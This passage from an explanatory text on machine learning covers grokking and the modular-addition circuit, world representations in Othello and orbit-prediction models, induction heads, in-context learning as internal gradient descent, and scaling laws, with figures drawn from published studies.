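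| Step | Strong pattern, two layers | Weak pattern, two layers | Loss, two layers | Either pattern, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 5.0 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 1% | 4.0 | 63% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 5% | 0.45 | 86% |
| 3,000 | 100% | 29% | 0.25 | 95% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 96% | 0.00 | 99% |

With two layers, the loss stays near 5 for about 700 steps, drops to about 0.5 by step 1,700, and then falls only slowly until the weak pattern starts to grow quickly. Each plateau occurs near a saddle point, where the learned strength of some pattern is still close to zero. With one layer, the loss has no plateaus, and both patterns approach their targets at the same relative pace.

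The exact solution requires uncorrelated inputs, starting weights that line up with the patterns, and very small steps. Simon and colleagues report that smaller starting weights and more layers strengthen the preference for strong patterns, and that ordinary nonlinear networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones. Learning strong patterns first may help networks generalize, since real regularities in data are usually stronger than noise.

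### Grokking

Linear networks can't show how training builds an algorithm. The standard example of a network learning one is modular addition, which adds two numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, five hours after nine is two.

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers with about 400,000 parameters on tables of operations like this one. They gave each number an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. They trained each network on some cells of a table and tested whether it could fill in the others.

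In their best-known run, the researchers trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. The network answered nearly all the training examples correctly within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect. The researchers named this delayed generalization grokking. The delay was longest when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalize. When the operation was combining permutations, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50%. With larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose more or less together. On one operation, $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, the network never generalized in the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table.

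### A circuit that adds by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a trained network does modular addition. Their transformer had one layer and added numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and its test accuracy jumped after about 10,000 steps. The circuit turns each number into an angle. It uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, raising a number by one turns the angle by 14/113 of a full circle, or 44.6 degrees. To add $a$ and $b$, with angles $A$ and $B$, the circuit does the following at each frequency:

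1. The table of token parameters supplies the cosine and sine of $A$ and of $B$.
2. The attention and nonlinear layers combine them into the cosine and sine of $A + B$, using the school identities $\cos(A+B) = \cos A\cos B - \sin A\sin B$ and $\sin(A+B) = \sin A\cos B + \cos A\sin B$.
3. For every possible answer $c$, with angle $C$, the output layer computes $\cos(A+B-C)$, which is a weighted sum of the two results of the previous step.

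The cosine is 1 when $c$ is correct, because whole turns don't change it. For 100 + 50 = 150, the correct answer is 37, and the difference of 113 is exactly 14 turns at frequency 14. The table shows the scores of the correct answer and two wrong ones if all frequencies count equally.

| Answer | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
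| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

At frequency 14 alone, 45 is almost indistinguishable from 37. The other frequencies separate them, and no wrong answer totals more than 2.59.

Step 2 requires products, and a layer only adds its inputs before the nonlinear step. But the nonlinear step can supply products. Squaring $u + v$, for example, gives a $2uv$ term. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, using a two-layer network that adds modulo 23. After training, they replaced the network's nonlinear function, which turns negative numbers into zero. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they used the absolute value or the square instead. It fell to about 4%, the same as guessing, when they used functions with no squared component, such as the cube.

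Nanda's team checked the circuit by removing or replacing parts of it. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss sharply. Removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%, so the rest of the output was noise. Of the 512 units in the nonlinear layer, 433 closely followed a simple formula in a single frequency. Replacing those units with their formulas raised the loss by 3% and left accuracy unchanged.

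### Why the jump comes late

Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to follow the circuit through training. For the first 1,400 steps, the network memorized its examples and did not use these frequencies. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, removing them raised the training loss more and more, so the circuit was taking over, though the ordinary training and test losses hardly changed. Test accuracy jumped only afterwards, between steps 9,400 and 14,000, as the memorized answers disappeared, so the jump came at the end of a gradual process.

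Weight decay probably drives the change. Once the training loss is close to zero, its slopes are tiny, but weight decay keeps shrinking every weight, so the network ends up producing the answers in the way that needs the smallest weights. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes the process as competition between a family of circuits that memorizes and one that generalizes. A memorizing circuit has to store every example, so it needs larger weights as the training set grows, while the rotation circuit stays the same. That would explain why networks generalize sooner with more data.

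The network that Nanda's team studied grokked only with weight decay or some other safeguard against overfitting. But the million-step run by Power and colleagues grokked without weight decay, so something else can also cause grokking. One proposed cause is occasional instability in the Adam optimizer.

The delay in grokking does not always occur, and it is not limited to neural networks. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic. They attribute it to a mismatch at large weights, where training loss is low but test loss is high. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it even in linear regression. Several groups describe grokking as a switch from lazy to rich training, in which the network first fits its examples with its initial random features and then slowly learns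 better ones.

### Why gradient descent finds waves

Any list of 113 weights is a sum of a constant and 56 waves of different frequencies. A unit with random weights therefore starts with a little of every frequency, and after training it has essentially one. According to an analysis by He and colleagues, each wave in each unit grows independently early in training, at a speed that depends on its size in the input and output weights and on how closely its phases in the two sets of weights match.

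Growth is faster than in the two-layer linear network because a unit's contribution contains three factors: the input weights for both numbers and the output weight. When the phases match, a wave grows at a speed proportional to the square of its size. In suitable units, a wave that starts at 0.010 reaches 1 when a rival that started at 0.009 has only reached 0.08, so a lead of about 10% has grown to about twelvefold. The random starting weights decide which frequency each unit ends up with, so He and colleagues call this a lottery.

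With enough units, every frequency dominates in at least one unit and the phases spread evenly around the circle, so errors in single units largely cancel. He and colleagues proved that in the ideal case only two false peaks remain, each at twice one of the inputs. For 3 + 10 modulo 23, the scores are proportional to 10.5 for the correct answer 13, 4.75 for 6 and 20, and −1 for every other answer.

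Their proofs assume a squared nonlinear function, tiny starting weights and a training set that contains every pair, and they cover only the early part of training. That setting has no unseen pairs, so the proofs don't apply to grokking. Their account of grokking comes from experiments that trained on 75% of the table. By the time the network had memorized its examples, each unit already had a leading frequency, and weight decay then removed the others. In the network studied by Nanda's team, by contrast, the final frequencies played no part in memorization. The two networks had different designs and were trained on different shares of the table, so both accounts may be right.

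The analysis also assumes that waves are the right way to describe the weights. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derived the waves from the training data. For a fixed $a$, the correct answer is always $b$ shifted by $a$ places, so when the weights are small, the main part of the gradient compares the weights for $b$ with a shifted copy of the output weights. Shifting a wave changes only its phase, and waves are the only lists of numbers for which this is true at every shift. The gradient therefore acts on each frequency separately.

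The method can predict structures nobody has looked for yet. Wang's team applied it to XOR, an operation that compares two binary numbers digit by digit and writes 1 where the digits differ. The method predicted patterns of 1 and −1 instead of smooth waves, and the trained networks developed them.

The evidence is good for early training, where the simplified gradient pointed in nearly the same direction as the real one, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. In a small test with addition modulo 7, about half the units settled on a frequency, and the simplified gradient predicted the winning frequency for 93% of those. Wang and colleagues don't claim that the approximation holds for the whole of training. Their experiments also show that the outcome depends heavily on weight decay. With 10% of the training labels random, a network without weight decay memorized everything and got every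 test example wrong. With moderate weight decay it generalized, and with ten times as much, training failed to converge.

Training can find different good solutions to the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that simple two-layer networks use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, while one-layer transformers use far fewer. It also notes that changing the training settings can produce different circuits.

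### Clean circuits and fractured ones

A small network trained on modular addition has little to learn beyond one exact rule, whereas a language model learns a vast number of overlapping regularities with one shared set of parameters. Language models contain some identifiable circuits, such as the induction heads that continue a repeated sequence, but Nanda and colleagues warn that their analysis of modular addition took a great deal of manual work and applies only to small networks on one task.

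*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) proposes that ordinary training often produces a messy internal structure, which it calls a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that separate parts of the network compute the same thing in different contexts. "Entangled" means that changing one behaviour also changes unrelated ones. The paper compares the result to software full of copied and pasted code.

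The main evidence from Kumar's team is a picture of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked, generation after generation. A small network produced each image by taking each pixel's position and returning its colour. The team copied the layout of the skull network, gave the copy random weights and trained it with SGD until it drew the same skull.

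In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and some units corresponded to the eyes, nose or mouth. Changing a single weight could open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only at the output, and changing any weight distorted the picture. Networks for two other Picbreeder images showed similar differences.

One objection is that the trained network may be orderly when described in the right way. In *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), networks that had learned modular multiplication seemed to use a dense mixture of all frequencies, until the right mathematical transform revealed a simple circuit that turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is $3^2$ and 4 is $3^4$, so multiplying them means adding the exponents to get $3^6$, which is 1. Kumar and colleagues answer that units in the trained skull network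 contain fine patterns that don't resemble a skull. They add that this network also breaks down when many weights change together in random directions, while the evolved one still varies sensibly. This evidence makes a hidden order less likely but can't rule one out.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Picbreeder's users could only build on networks whose small changes gave appealing pictures, so they indirectly selected for the property that the weight changes measure. The trained network saw every pixel, so it could draw a perfect skull without using its symmetry, whereas the modular-addition networks had to fill in unseen cells to do well on the test, and weight decay favoured solutions that could. Kumar and colleagues say that SGD does not necessarily produce fractured representations. Two papers from November 2026 build on the hypothesis. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) adds a second loss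 that rewards regular internal patterns, and *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) argues that tidy representations are rare among solutions to a task. That is compatible with the volume hypothesis, which concerns what a network computes, not how tidily it does so.

The evidence for such fractures in large models is thin. Kumar and colleagues point out that whether OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 could add up a list of objects depended on what the objects were. They concede that such failures fade in larger models, but argue that the fractures may remain even when the answers are right. If so, they would affect further learning. For example, if separate parts of a model do the arithmetic in calculus and in physics, a better method learned in one subject would not carry over to the other. Fine-tuning might not repair this. Simon and colleagues cite evidence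 that fine-tuning a language model is close to lazy training, which uses the features the model already has.

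## Why learning to predict text teaches other abilities

A network trained on modular addition develops a circuit for adding because adding is its whole task. In pretraining, the loss measures only the probability of the next token, yet the resulting models can also calculate, write programs and play chess. The usual explanation has four premises:

1. A model's expected loss is the unavoidable randomness of the text plus the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones. A lower loss therefore means a better model of whatever produced the text.
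2. Text records calculations, games, arguments and events. Past some point, predicting it better requires keeping track of these things.
3. A model has a limited number of parameters, and a rule takes up fewer of them than a list of all its cases.
4. Gradient descent finds such rules.

The formula in the first premise is a mathematical identity, but the rest of the argument depends on the text, the network and the training, and experiments support it only under certain conditions.

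### Prediction as compression

Let $p$ be the true probabilities of the possible next tokens and $q$ the model's probabilities. The expected loss is

$$-\sum p \ln q = H(p) + \sum p \ln \frac{p}{q}$$

The entropy $H(p)$ is the loss of a perfect predictor, and no change to the model can reduce it. The last term, the gap, is never negative and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree. In the earlier tea and coffee example, the entropy is 0.56, and a model that gives "tea" a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.75 has a gap of 0.09.

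Claude Shannon's information theory, published in 1948, relates a model's loss to how well it can compress text. A good code uses about $-\log_2 q$ bits for a token to which the model gives probability $q$, so a model with a lower loss compresses the text into a smaller file. K2-Horizon's training text would take up about 34 terabytes under a code that treated all of its roughly 250,000 tokens as equally likely. Using the finished model's predictions reduces this to the 2.7 terabytes calculated earlier, plus 0.76 terabytes for the model itself. Word frequencies and grammar account for much of the reduction. Shrinking the file further requires the model to capture regularities that are harder to find, such as the rules of arithmetic.

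Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) quote him in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* and call the intuition natural but not formal.

The identity concerns only the probabilities of text, so if two different processes give every text the same probability, the loss can't distinguish a model of one from a model of the other. The loss is also an average, so it can barely change when a model gets much better at something rare. If one token in 100,000 is the answer to a multiplication, raising the model's probability for these answers from 10% to 100% lowers the average loss by about 0.00002. And because nobody knows the entropy of natural text, nobody can say how far K2-Horizon's final loss of 0.98 is above it.

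### What prediction requires a model to track

Some tokens are hard to predict without working out what determines them. The number after "347 + 586 =" is the result of an addition, and the next move in a chess record has to be legal in a position that the record doesn't show. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) suggests that next-token prediction on diverse enough data may produce a mixture of predictive models, including models of actions and their effects.

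Computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction that began in the study of chaotic systems, describes more precisely what a predictor needs. Suppose a source emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and keeps repeating this cycle. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point can predict optimally by keeping a probability for each of the three positions in the cycle and updating the probabilities after every token. Researchers call this set of probabilities a belief state.

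| Tokens so far | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the token after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 50% |
| 0, 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 1, 0 | 50% | 25% |

In a sequence that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit, an observer who has just seen 0 then 1 knows that a random bit comes next, followed by a 0. After 1 then 0, the observer can't tell whether the 0 was the random bit or the start of a new cycle. The next token is equally uncertain in both cases, but the tokens after it are not, so a predictor that discarded the difference between the cases would need it one step later.

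Shai's team trained small transformers on the output of random processes like this one and looked for belief states inside them. For a process with three hidden states, the theory predicts that the possible belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. A linear map from the network's 64 internal values per token reproduced this fractal. When the researchers shuffled which belief state belonged to which input and fitted the map again, it sent every point to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting alone had not produced the fractal.

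They also used a process that emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched distances between belief states ($R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but poorly matched distances between next-token probabilities ($R^2$ of 0.31). The network therefore represented differences that mattered only for later tokens, although the loss at each position scores only the prediction of the next token.

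*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to two agents that react to each other's actions. The researchers proved that an observer needs only a separate belief about each agent, rather than a probability for every combination of their states, provided that those states start out uncorrelated. If one agent has 3 relevant states and the other has 9, this reduces the belief from 26 independent numbers to 10. A transformer trained on the agents' joint behaviour kept the two beliefs in separate subspaces of its internal values, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992. When the researchers replaced the belief about one agent with one taken from a different sequence, the predictions moved about 98% of the way to those the theory gives for the new belief. In some of the processes they tried, the predictions did not respond to such edits.

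This is strong evidence that training on prediction can produce the summary that optimal prediction needs. But the experimenters wrote these processes and knew every hidden state, while nobody has a complete list of the hidden states behind natural text.

### Tables and rules

A table of the sums of all pairs of whole numbers below 1,000 has a million entries. The addition method taught in school needs only 200 facts, one for each pair of digits with and without a carry, and a way to apply them column by column. For numbers below a million, the table grows to a trillion entries, more than the 379 billion parameters of the largest K2-Horizon model, but the school method still needs only the same 200 facts.

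A rule saves space only if it covers enough cases. The multiplication table up to ten has only 100 entries, so storing them may well take less space than storing a rule for computing them. Birthdays and the names of rivers follow no rule, so a model has to store them one by one. Gan and colleagues report that the number of facts a model can store grows in proportion to its size.

The rule also has to suit the network. In 999,999 + 1, the carry passes through six columns in turn, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of steps in sequence per token. A model could also use something between a full table and one compact rule, such as thousands of shallow rules that each cover a few cases.

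Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, tested when training favours the general rule. They built artificial worlds where actions move an agent between 1,024 numbered states. In one kind of world, "left" and "right" undo each other, so if left leads from state 2 to state 1, right must lead from 1 to 2. They trained on 95% of the moves and tested on the rest, all of which followed from the training moves and the rule.

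When the training sequences showed the state after every action, the models learned all the training moves but did no better than chance on unseen ones. They could reach a low loss by storing each move separately. The researchers then hid the intermediate states in the same paths, so the models had to predict where two actions in a row would lead. Average accuracy on the unseen moves rose to 96% for three types of rule. Under both kinds of training, the models failed on a fourth type, in which repeating an action several times leads back to the start.

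Wording had a similar effect on pretrained language models that Detkov and Thomson fine-tuned on family relations. They took the relations from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and changed the people's names. Models fine-tuned on sentences such as "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera" drew the implied conclusions about 1% of the time. Models fine-tuned on sentences such as "Dana's parent's parent is Vera" correctly named unseen grandparents 73% of the time. But they still failed to learn that if Ines is Dana's parent, then Dana is Ines's child.

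Training a model to predict text favours a rule over looking up memorised answers only when the rule improves predictions in ways that lookup can't, even if the rule is true and shorter. Ordinary writing often skips steps, so pretraining probably encourages both lookup and rules, in proportions nobody has measured.

### What an Othello model represents

The best-known test of whether gradient descent finds such structure uses the game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of opposing discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A transcript lists only the squares played, so working out the colour of a disc can require following the whole game.

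In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million transcripts of random legal Othello games, without telling it the rules or the shape of the board. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. They then chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, and trained again. The error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorized transcripts can't explain the result.

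The researchers looked for the board with probes, which are small classifiers that read a property from a network's internal values. A two-layer probe misclassified 1.7% of the squares, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. To find out whether the model used this information, they adjusted the internal values until the probe classified one disc as the other colour, then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game can reach.

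Linear probes, which compute only a weighted sum, at first misjudged at least 20% of the squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) traced the errors to the labels. The model encodes each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, and a linear probe works well with those labels. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board from their internal features with up to 99% accuracy.

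High probe accuracy alone can mislead. Garg (2026) calculated in *How High Is 0.6?* that one can guess 80% of the squares correctly from who placed each disc, ignoring all later colour changes. The linear black-and-white probe scored 74%, so it is no evidence that the model tracks those changes. With the labels "mine" and "theirs", the linear probe scored 99%, closing 92% of the gap between the simple guess and a perfect score. This is good evidence that the model does track the changes.

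*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report, found that the model works out the state of the board using many local rules instead of one general procedure. One rule is that if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This is wrong if B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move, but later layers usually correct the mistake.

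Commenters on the report replied that local rules may be the best the architecture allows. Updating the board move by move takes up to 60 sequential steps, but the network has only eight layers. It also can't reuse the finished board from an earlier position, because that board becomes available only in the late layers, too late for the current position to use. A set of local checks that run in parallel could still be one algorithm if a short description generates them all.

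Neural networks can learn more than shallow rules, at least in chess. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the chess engine Leela Chess Zero represents future best moves and relies on them in some positions. However, that network learned to choose strong moves, not to predict text.

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) points out that such tasks are too complex to show exactly which property of the data produces the representation. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) addressed this by changing only the rules of Othello. In one variant a disc may go next to any disc of the same colour, in another discs never change colour, and a third combines both changes. The table shows how well a linear probe reads the board (1 is perfect)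 and how well edits made using the probe change the predicted moves. An edit score of 1 means the predictions match the edited board, and −1 means they match the original.

| Placement rule | Discs change colour | Reading the board | Editing the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 0.975 | 0.82 |
| Next to own colour | Yes | 0.947 | 0.35 |
| Next to own colour | No | 0.988 | −0.23 |
| Standard | No | 1.000 | −0.95 |

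The probe reads the board well in every version, but edits work reliably only under the full rules. The two middle edit scores vary noticeably between training runs. In the last version, every game fills the same checkerboard, so each square always has the same colour and the model never needs to represent the colour separately. Brodjian and colleagues argue that prediction forces a model to keep only the smallest summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the full past does, and simpler rules allow a summary that differs more from the real board. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, saw the same thing when they fine-tuned Othello models to output the board. The boards often contained errors but still often gave exactly the right set of legal moves.

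The theory also suggests how to make a model learn more. Brodjian's team simulated two discs drifting past an observer who sees only a row of brightness values. Edits to the discs' positions through the probe mostly failed. The researchers then changed the observer's viewpoint at every step and made the model fix its internal state before it received the next viewpoint. In the version with eight brightness values, the edit score rose from 0.21 to 0.55. A state must contain more of the scene to work for many viewpoints. Text may have a similar effect because it describes the same events from many sides, but this experiment did not involve text.

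### Orbits without Newton's law

Vafa's team asked whether a model that predicts planetary motion has learned the law behind it. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a star and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

Under Newton's law, the gravitational force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a small sample of true forces, reasoning that a model already organized around the law should learn them easily. Its force predictions were poor. They then fine-tuned it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fit its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples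 of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, where $m_1$ is one of the masses, and did not depend on distance. The same program recovered the correct law every time from the predictions of a model that received the true masses, velocities and positions.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute much of this failure to how Vafa's team encoded the data. The team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token with random starting values. Nothing in the input indicated that neighbouring bins were close together. Even after training, the tokens represented positions only roughly, which made it hard for the model to calculate distances and therefore forces that depend on distance.

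Liu's team therefore trained transformers on simpler orbits with plain numerical coordinates. Models given 100 past positions encoded the dimensions of the elliptical orbit with an $R^2$ of about 0.998, but the force with an $R^2$ of only about 0.9. Models given just two past positions encoded the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.999 and the ellipse less well. The models given 100 positions predicted more accurately. Their encoding resembled the description of orbits by Johannes Kepler, who identified them as ellipses before Newton explained them.

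Predicting orbits does not require Newton's law, and fitting an ellipse works better when there is a long record of positions. The law is more useful for tasks that were not in the training data, such as finding forces. Liu's evidence is weaker than Vafa's in one respect, because it shows that a probe can read the force from the model, but not that the model can use it on a new task. Neither experiment tests what happens when a model learns from text about orbits, tides and falling objects together, where a shared law would save more space.

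### Whether a predictor can outdo its sources

Another objection is that a perfect predictor of human text would reproduce human mistakes. If 40% of written answers to a problem are wrong, a model must assign wrong answers a total probability of 40% to reach the lowest possible loss.

But the model can do better than its sources. If it gives the right answer a probability of 60%, a program that always picks the most probable answer will be right every time. In 2024, Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained transformers on chess games between weak players, and some of the models played better than anyone in their data when restricted mostly to their most probable moves. This method works when people make different errors, but if most of the sources share a misconception, picking the most probable answer reproduces it.

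Predicting a text can also be harder than writing it. An author reporting the outcome of an experiment only has to copy it down, while a predictor has to estimate it from the description of the experiment. So human ability does not set an upper limit on what the loss rewards. The mathematical results of 2026 don't show how far prediction alone can go, because the models that produced them were also trained on rewards.

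### In-context learning and induction heads

In-context learning is a clear example of a flexible ability that comes from prediction. If a prompt reads "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Kenya:", a language model will probably continue with "Nairobi". If the examples pair countries with currencies instead, it will probably continue with "shilling". Nobody states the task, and the model's parameters do not change. OpenAI researchers drew wide attention to this ability in 2020 with GPT-3.

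Predicting text teaches a model to learn from context because every document has regularities of its own, such as invented names, a recurring format or a writer's favourite phrases. A model that picks these up from the earlier part of a document predicts the rest better, which lowers its loss.

The best-understood mechanism is the induction head, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2021. It uses two attention heads, the parallel attention units within a layer, in two different layers. Suppose the surname "Pellworth" appears early in a story as the tokens "Pell" and "worth", and the current token is "Pell" again:

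1. At every position, a head in an earlier layer copies information about the preceding token. The position of the first "worth" therefore also carries the information that "Pell" came just before it.
2. At the current position, a head in a later layer searches for earlier positions whose preceding token matches the current one. It finds the first "worth".
3. That head copies what it found to the output, which raises the probability of "worth".

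The circuit works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. A table of every possible pair in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would have 10 billion entries and still wouldn't contain the names in a new story.

In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues, also at Anthropic, followed these heads through training. They measured in-context learning as the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th. In models with at least two layers, this difference grew sharply early in training, to about 0.4, during the same short period when the induction heads formed. One-layer models, which can't contain the circuit, showed no such jump. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of the in-context learning. For larger models, the evidence was mostly that in-context learning improved at the same time as the heads formed.

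Copying a surname is much simpler than inferring a task such as naming capitals. Olsson's team found that some induction heads also match tokens that are similar but not identical, including words in different languages. But in 2025, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared types of attention head in 12 language models and found that, especially in the larger ones, learning a task from examples depended mainly on heads that carry a compact representation of the task. Many of these heads had been induction heads earlier in training.

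### Gradient descent inside the forward pass

In 2023 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues argued that a transformer can learn from the examples in its prompt by carrying out a form of gradient descent in its internal values while its parameters stay fixed.

Suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and then asks for the value that goes with 3. Ordinary gradient descent would fit a model $y = wx$, starting from $w = 0$. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, its slope at $w = 0$ is $-(1 \times 2 + 2 \times 4) = -10$. One step with a learning rate of 0.2 gives $w = 2$, so the model predicts 6.

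An attention head can reach the same answer without ever computing $w$. It multiplies the new input, 3, by each example's input to get scores of 3 and 6. It then multiplies each score by the example's output and adds the results, which gives 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30. Scaling by 0.2 gives 6. The two calculations always agree, because both compute

$$\eta \sum_i y_i\, x_i\, x_{\text{new}}$$

in a different order. When the inputs are lists of numbers, the products become sums over their entries, and further layers can carry out further steps.

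Von Oswald's team trained transformers on large numbers of small regression problems like this one. A one-layer network closely matched a single step of gradient descent. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent and matched a version that also rescales the inputs between steps. Kwangjun Ahn and colleagues proved in the same year that a one-layer network of this type reaches its lowest training loss when it carries out one gradient step, with a step size adjusted for each direction.

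The two calculations match only if attention omits the usual step that turns scores into shares adding up to one. The networks also trained on regression problems, not text. Lingfeng Shen and colleagues argued in 2023 that the proposed weights differ from those of real language models. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, they found that changing the order of the examples affected in-context learning differently from actual gradient descent on the same examples.

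Even on regression, trained transformers may not be using gradient descent internally. Deqing Fu and colleagues found in 2023 that a trained transformer's error falls much faster from layer to layer than it would under gradient descent. The rate was closer to that of Newton's method, which uses curvature as well as slopes, with each middle layer matching about three steps. The transformers also handled problems in which the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, where gradient descent is slow. The safer conclusion is that training can build an iterative fitting procedure into a forward pass, and that the procedure depends on the task and the architecture.

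Whether a model learns a general procedure also depends on its training data. In 2023, Allan Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on regression problems and varied the number of different problems in the training set. When there were few, the networks behaved as if they had stored a table of the training problems and identified which one the prompt came from. When there were enough, the networks behaved as if they had learned a general rule, and they solved problems that were not in the training set.

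Garg tested such a procedure with prompts that each contained the results of several studies of the same effect, along with each study's sampling error. The best way to combine the results depends on how much the true effect varies between studies. The prompts did not include this variation, so the network had to infer it from the scatter of the results. On prompts like those in training, the network's error was within 3% of the minimum possible for someone who knew the variation. Garg then used prompts in which sampling error accounted for most of the scatter. The network's internal estimate of the variation was as good as before, relative to what could be inferred from the data, but the error of its final answers was more than twice the minimum for these prompts.

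## Smooth loss and sudden abilities

Researchers can forecast a large model's loss fairly accurately from a series of smaller ones. Its abilities are much harder to forecast, even if abilities such as in-context learning develop because they lower the loss. Some abilities appear abruptly while the loss falls smoothly.

### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss falls as a power law in its size. When there is plenty of training data,

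$$L \propto N^{-0.076}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters. Each doubling of the size lowers the loss by about 5%, whatever the starting size, so halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. Similar laws hold for the amount of data and the amount of computation.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the law in 2022 to find the best use of a fixed computing budget:

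$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $D$ is the number of training tokens and $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other two terms are the extra loss from limited model size and limited data. Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so with a fixed number of operations, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens.

In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI found that the constants Hoffmann's team had published fitted the data poorly. Their estimates were $E = 1.817$, $A = 482$, $\alpha = 0.3478$, $B = 2085$ and $\beta = 0.3658$. The table applies them to three models trained with the same amount of compute.

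| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion | 0.35 trillion | 0.050 | 0.125 | 1.992 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 17.5 billion | 5.6 trillion | 0.132 | 0.045 | 1.994 |

The best choice is about 20 tokens per parameter. The size and data of DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, were close to those in the first row. Hoffmann's team trained a new model, Chinchilla, with the size and data in the second row, and it beat Gopher on most tests.

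Developers still fit such laws to a series of small models and use them to choose the size and token count of the large run. But Hoffmann's team minimised only the compute used in training, and a smaller model also needs less compute every time someone uses it. Developers therefore now train on far more tokens per parameter. K2-Horizon's largest model processed about 630 tokens for each of its active parameters. The comparison with the Hoffmann team's figure of 20 is rough, because that team studied models that use every parameter for every token.

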